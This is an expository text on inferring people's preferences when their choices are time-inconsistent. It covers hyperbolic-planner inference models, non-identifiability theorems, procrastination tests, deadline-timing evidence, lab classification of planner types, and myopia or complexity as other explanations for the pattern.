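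In one example, the same person takes three walks and ends up at a donut store twice and at a café once. Under a model without time inconsistency, the person prefers donuts and the trip to the café was an error. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because all three walks fit a planner who gives in to temptation on some routes and avoids it on others. This probability is higher when the prior probability of very noisy choice is lower, so the conclusion depends partly on the modeller's assumptions about noise.

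### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Evans and colleagues tested the model by showing similar walks to people and asking them to explain what they saw.

In the first experiment, 120 subjects saw either Alice's or Beth's route. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. The other explanations were that the walker wanted variety, preferred the donut store, or preferred a long walk. This shows that people find temptation a plausible explanation when someone suggests it to them and they have already seen evidence of a preference for the café.

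The second experiment dropped the earlier walks and the assurance that the walker was well informed, and asked subjects to write their own explanations. Thirty-one subjects explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories and compared them with how well each kind of planner explained the route in the model. The subjects and the model agreed on the three most plausible properties of the walker. Both ranked temptation below false beliefs, such as not knowing that a closer donut store was open, and plain preferences, such as liking one donut store better than the other. The model ranks them this way because even a planner known to be naive takes Alice's route only if its utilities fall in a narrow band, whereas someone who doesn't know about the closer store takes it under many different utilities.

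In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the three walks and judged whether the walker preferred the café or donuts. The result was 54 per cent for the café, compared with the model's 0.59. The reported 95 per cent interval is plus or minus 7 points, or 47 to 61 per cent, which includes one half. If each subject gave a single yes-or-no answer, 7 points is closer to one standard error, and the interval should be about twice as wide. With either interval, the data don't show that most people would side with the model. But they count against the assumption that people simply take the most frequent choice as the preferred one, which would have produced a large majority for donuts.

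All three experiments compare the model with subjects' judgements about the walkers. The walkers were drawings, with no actual preferences to check against, so the model and the subjects could be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues say that finding other standards of comparison is a priority for further work.

### What unlimited data would leave unknown

Three walks are very little evidence, but Skalse and Abate prove that even a long record often wouldn't settle what the person wants. Their observer knows the exact probability of every act in every state, the discount function, the noise level and the planner's type, and has to find only the rewards.

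Consider two sophisticated planners with k = 1 who face the gym problem with different tastes. Going home is worth 0 to both.

| Reward for | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | −1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits a step later | 30 | 0 |

Inside the gym, exercise is worth −16 + 15 = −1 to Ann and −1 + 0 = −1 to Ben. If they forecast their later choices without noise, as Skalse and Abate assume, both expect to go home, so buying is worth −1 to each. They therefore assign the same value to every act and choose each act with the same probability at any noise level, so no number of observed choices would tell them apart. With α = 1, for example, each buys 27 per cent of the time and, once inside, exercises 27 per cent of the time.

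Yet an adviser would want to give them opposite advice. Judged by exponential discounting with δ = 0.9, exercise is worth −16 + 27 = 11 to Ann, so she should buy a membership and use it. It is worth −1 to Ben, so he should stay at home.

The ambiguity comes from the softmax rule. The logarithm of the ratio between two acts' probabilities is α times the difference between their values, so choices reveal only the differences in value between acts available in the same state, not their overall level. After exercising, Ann and Ben have only one act available, so their behaviour there can't show whether the benefits are worth 30 or 0. By Theorem 6, in a problem that must end within a fixed number of steps, two sets of rewards produce the same sophisticated softmax behaviour if and only if, in each state, switching from one set to the other changes the values of all acts by the same amount. That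 amount can vary from state to state. Theorem 7 is the same result for naive planners, using the act values a naive planner computes.

If both planners are naive, Ben needs one more change to behave like Ann. From the desk he would value exercise at −0.5 and expect to go home, so he buys as often as Ann only if he likes owning a membership card and values buying at 1. With that change, the two behave identically, and the observer can't distinguish someone who overestimates their future willpower from someone who enjoys having the card.

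Two further theorems show that this is a general problem. Theorem 9 covers almost every problem with a fixed end. It requires, roughly, that the agent's acts make some difference to the state it reaches next. For any set of rewards, there is another set that produces the same observed behaviour but a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with δ, unless δ equals the weight that the observed planner gives to a reward one step away. Ann and Ben illustrate the exception. When k = 1, the hyperbolic weight at one step is 1/2. With δ = 1/2, exercise is worth −1 to both, so the best advice to both is to stay at home.

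Theorem 8 assumes less about discounting but more about the problem. If the planner's weights depart from an exponential curve with a given δ anywhere within the longest possible run, the ambiguity arises in at least one problem. Both theorems also apply when the observer wants to predict another non-exponential planner whose discount function differs from that of the observed planner. For example, the observer might learn rewards from a very impatient hyperbolic discounter to predict what a less impatient one would do.

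These results apply directly to the method of Evans and colleagues. Every observation is equally likely under Ann and Ben, so Bayes' rule leaves their prior odds unchanged. The program still returns a distribution that looks precise, but along this line the prior determines the result. Letting k, α and the type vary as well adds more ambiguity. In this gym, for example, a sophisticated hyperbolic planner with k = 1 acts exactly like an exponential one with δ = 1/2.

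The theorems concern behaviour in one fixed problem, and a second problem can distinguish planners who behave identically in the first. If the benefits of exercise arrived after two steps instead of one, exercise would be worth −16 + 10 = −6 to Ann and still −1 to Ben, so Ben would exercise more often. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that combines several environments in this way for exponential agents.

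### Adding a chance that nobody uses

Changing the problem can also reveal the planner's type. Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, considers a person who must do a task exactly once and compares when they do it under different sets of opportunities. The term-paper example from *Doing It Now or Later* illustrates this. Writing the paper takes an effort of 3 in week 1, 5 in week 2 or 8 in week 3, and the student halves all future costs.

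| Weeks on offer | Naive student writes in | Sophisticated student writes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 1 |

When only two weeks are available, the naive and sophisticated students behave alike, because there is no later choice to forecast. If those are weeks 1 and 3, both students write in week 1. If week 2 is added, the naive student plans to write in week 2, puts it off again and writes in week 3. The added week delays the naive student even though it goes unused. The sophisticated student still writes in week 1.

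Adding week 3 to the offer of weeks 1 and 2 has the opposite effect on the sophisticated student. This student would have written in week 2, but now foresees that the week-2 self would put the paper off until week 3. Waiting would therefore feel like 4, compared with 3 for writing at once, so the student writes in week 1. Here too the added week goes unused, but it makes the student write earlier.

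A person with consistent preferences never changes their choice because of an option they don't take. Freeman proves that when an unused opportunity changes what someone does, a naive person can only move later, and a sophisticated person can only move to a time before the added opportunity. An extra chance can only make waiting look better to the naive person, who assumes they will use it as they would now like to. The sophisticated person ignores an extra chance that their later self wouldn't take. If the later self would take it, either they do or an earlier self acts first to prevent that.

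The test is more robust than fitting β to data because the proof needs no particular discount function and the selves may disagree for any reason, such as a film that opens on Wednesday. For quasi-hyperbolic planners, Freeman also shows that if the available options are varied enough, a person can show the naive kind of reversal exactly when their believed β is above their true β, and the sophisticated kind exactly when their believed β is below 1. A partially naive person can therefore show both, in different sets of options. Counting reversals to rank people by self-knowledge works only with sets of three options, because with four a partially naive student can show an early reversal that a fully sophisticated one doesn't.

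Freeman gives the example of a professor who moves a deadline from the start of the exam period to the end. A naive student may plan to use the extra time well and start later, while a sophisticated student may finish sooner than under the original deadline, fearing that they would otherwise end up writing just before an important exam.

The test assumes that people know in advance how much effort each opportunity will take. If they don't, a time-consistent student can fail it. Suppose the paper takes 4 units of effort on day 1 and 5 on day 3, so the student writes it on day 1. Then the professor adds day 2, when the paper will take 0 units if a friend can help and 10 if not, with equal probability. Waiting now takes ½ × 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5 units on average, so the student waits. Half the time the friend is busy and the student writes the paper on day 3, which looks like naive procrastination.

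### Why a rush before the deadline proves little

The same uncertainty makes last-minute action a weaker sign of procrastination. Some economists have treated people who act just before a deadline, such as employees choosing a health plan or patent officers meeting a quota, as probably present-biased. Heidhues and Strack's *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2021) shows that even people without present bias would rush before a deadline if acting were harder on some days than others.

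Suppose a form must be filed within five days, and the nuisance of filing it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10 each day. A person who doesn't discount at all holds out for a convenient day, waiting whenever today's nuisance is greater than what they expect if they wait. The expected nuisance on the last day is 5, so on the fourth day they file if the nuisance is below 5. Someone who waits until the fourth day therefore expects a nuisance of 3.75, which is the threshold on the third day, and so on back to the start. Among people who haven't yet filed, the share who file is 26 per cent on day 1, then 30, 38, 50 and finally 100 per cent.

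Heidhues and Strack prove that when the costs or benefits come from the same distribution every day, this share never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's δ, β and believed β. Conversely, they prove that for any δ and β, and any pattern of shares that never falls and stays strictly between 0 and 1, some distribution of payoffs makes a sophisticated person produce exactly that pattern. The same holds for a fully naive person if δ is below 1 and missing the deadline carries a penalty. Even an observer who knows the exact probabilities therefore can't tell from the timing of the task whether someone is present-biased.

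Researchers usually address this problem by assuming a particular shape for the payoff distribution, but their estimates then depend on the shape. In a five-period example from Heidhues and Strack, the agent is time-consistent (β = 1) and payoffs are uniformly distributed. An analyst who knows the true mean, standard deviation and δ, but assumes one of four other standard shapes, estimates β at between 0.56 and 0.82. For some of these shapes, the fit is so close that the analyst would have no sign of the error. In another example, a time-consistent person and a sophisticated one with β = 0.8 each have thirty days to pay a parking fine. They face different cost distributions, yet their chances of paying on any given day differ by at most half a percentage point.

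If the analyst also knew how much a person would pay each day to be rid of the task, the pattern of those amounts would separate impatience from the hope that the task will be easier on a later day. In the five-period example, five days of such data still don't usefully narrow down β, but twenty days give a close estimate if δ is known. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider describe the impossibility result as applying to a fixed environment with a single deadline, so it does not rule out tests like Freeman's, which vary what people can do.

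### Sorting people into types

Hey and Panaccione (2009) looked for the types directly in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* Each of 71 subjects in Rome worked through 27 problems. In each problem, the subject divided €40 between two options, left and right, with stated probabilities. Chance picked one option, and the subject divided the money placed there between two further options, also with stated probabilities. Chance then picked one of these, and the subject kept the money on it if the computer drew that problem for payment at the end.

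The preference reversals here come from attitudes to risk, not discounting. Hey and Panaccione assume that subjects distort probabilities, so a chance of 0.6 may count for more or less than 0.6, depending on how the outcomes rank. As in the resolute choosers' lottery examples, a person can then prefer one division of the money before the first draw and another after it.

One example is a moderately risk-averse subject who overweights small chances of the best outcomes, in a problem where left has a 60 per cent chance at both stages.

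| Type | Left at the first stage | Of that, left at the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | €25.55 | €18.33 |
| Naive | €25.55 | €12.78 |
| Sophisticated | €20.00 | €10.00 |
| Myopic | €20.00 | €10.00 |

The resolute and naive subjects make the same first choice but choose differently after the draw, as they did in the gym problem. The myopic subject, which the gym programs didn't include, treats the first choice as if it were the last. In this problem its choices can't be distinguished from the sophisticated subject's, so the experiment needed many problems with different probabilities.

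Hey and Panaccione estimated each subject's risk aversion, probability distortion and noise under each type, then chose the type that fitted best. The resolute type fitted best for 39 subjects (55 per cent), sophisticated for 16 (23 per cent), naive for 9 and myopic for 7. The study's conclusion swaps the shares of naive and myopic subjects.

The classification is less firm than these shares suggest. For 35 of the 71 subjects, no type fitted significantly better than the others at the 5 per cent level. This is partly to be expected, because all four types behave alike when they don't distort probabilities and so have no inconsistency to resolve. Among the 35 subjects who clearly did distort probabilities, 24 were resolute, 7 sophisticated, 2 naive and 2 myopic. In Hey and Panaccione's simulations with known types, the method always classified resolute and naive subjects correctly, but it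 misclassified myopic ones as resolute 12 per cent of the time.

In an earlier experiment on risk that Hey ran with Lotito, most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. Many people stuck to a plan in both studies, but the studies differ in how many failed to foresee that they might not.

These results are hard to apply to hyperbolic discounters, because the subjects made their second choice soon after the first and nothing they did in between took effort or gave immediate pleasure. Keeping to a plan for splitting €25 is much easier than exercising when you could rest instead, so the same person could be resolute in the Rome experiment and naive about exercise.

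### Patient people who see the future dimly

All of these methods assume that a preference reversal comes from the planner's preferences. In *Myopia and Discounting*, the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson (2017) propose another source. Their agents are perfectly patient but have to estimate how good a future event will be, and these estimates get less reliable the further away the event is.

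Suppose that an event t steps away has true value u, and the agent's mental simulation returns u plus random noise with variance σ²t. The agent also knows that such values are spread around zero with variance v. The best estimate then shrinks the simulated value towards zero:

estimate = simulated value × v/(v + σ²t) = simulated value/(1 + kt), with k = σ²/v

On average, the agent's estimate is u/(1 + kt), the hyperbolic formula. A month in advance, an agent with k = 1 therefore tends to plan on taking the $110, but on the day it tends to take the $100, as a hyperbolic discounter would. At the gym desk, its estimates average −8 for the effort and 10 for the benefits, so it buys the membership. Once inside, they average −16 and 15, so it goes home.

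Sophisticated hyperbolic planners and Gabaix and Laibson's agent respond differently to commitment devices. A sophisticated hyperbolic planner would pay for a friend to fine it for skipping the gym, because its later self wants something else. Gabaix and Laibson's agent wouldn't pay, because its later self wants the same things and sees them more clearly, so a fine would only enforce a decision made on worse information. A naive planner would also refuse to pay, but because it expects to exercise anyway.

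Take-up of commitment devices only partly distinguishes between the accounts. Freeman cites two field studies in which 28 and 35 per cent of people accepted a free device. Their acceptance is hard to explain if everyone is patient and dim-sighted. Those who refused could be naive, have blurred foresight, or even be sophisticated. Heidhues and Strack show that when the payoffs of a task come from the same distribution every day, even a sophisticated present-biased person never wants a shorter deadline, because each extra day is another chance of a convenient day.

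In *Complexity and Time*, Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea (2023) asked subjects to value payments that would arrive immediately but would shrink by a fixed proportion for each of a number of steps. Subjects did not have to wait for the money, so impatience could not affect their answers, and the correct answers follow an exponential curve. Their valuations still showed the same hyperbolic pattern as their choices about delayed money. Subjects who made larger errors in valuing the shrinking payments tended to show the pattern more strongly in their choices about delayed money. The pattern was also stronger among people who were unsure of their own answers.

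An invented example shows how arithmetic errors produce the curve. If $100 loses 4 per cent at each step, it is worth $96 after one step and about $61 after twelve. Someone who finds the sum hard and gives rough answers nearer the middle of the range might say $85 and $65. Those answers imply a loss of 15 per cent in the first step and only about 2.4 per cent in each later one. An economist who thought the steps were months would therefore estimate a severe present bias.

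Enke and colleagues conclude that ignoring complexity greatly inflates estimates of present bias. Their evidence concerns choices about sums of money, which require calculation. It applies less clearly to someone in a changing room who doesn't feel like exercising, since that reluctance doesn't depend on arithmetic.

The inference program's list of planner types was therefore too short. An agent with blurred foresight could be added as another type, but its average behaviour in the gym is the same as the naive planner's, so unused memberships alone would not distinguish the two. Helping the person imagine the benefits might distinguish them. If a trainer's description halved the noise in the simulation, k would fall to 0.5 and exercise would look worth −16 + 20 = 4 on average to a patient person with blurred foresight in the changing room, who would stay. A naive hyperbolic discounter would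 still go home, because they already pictured the benefits correctly.
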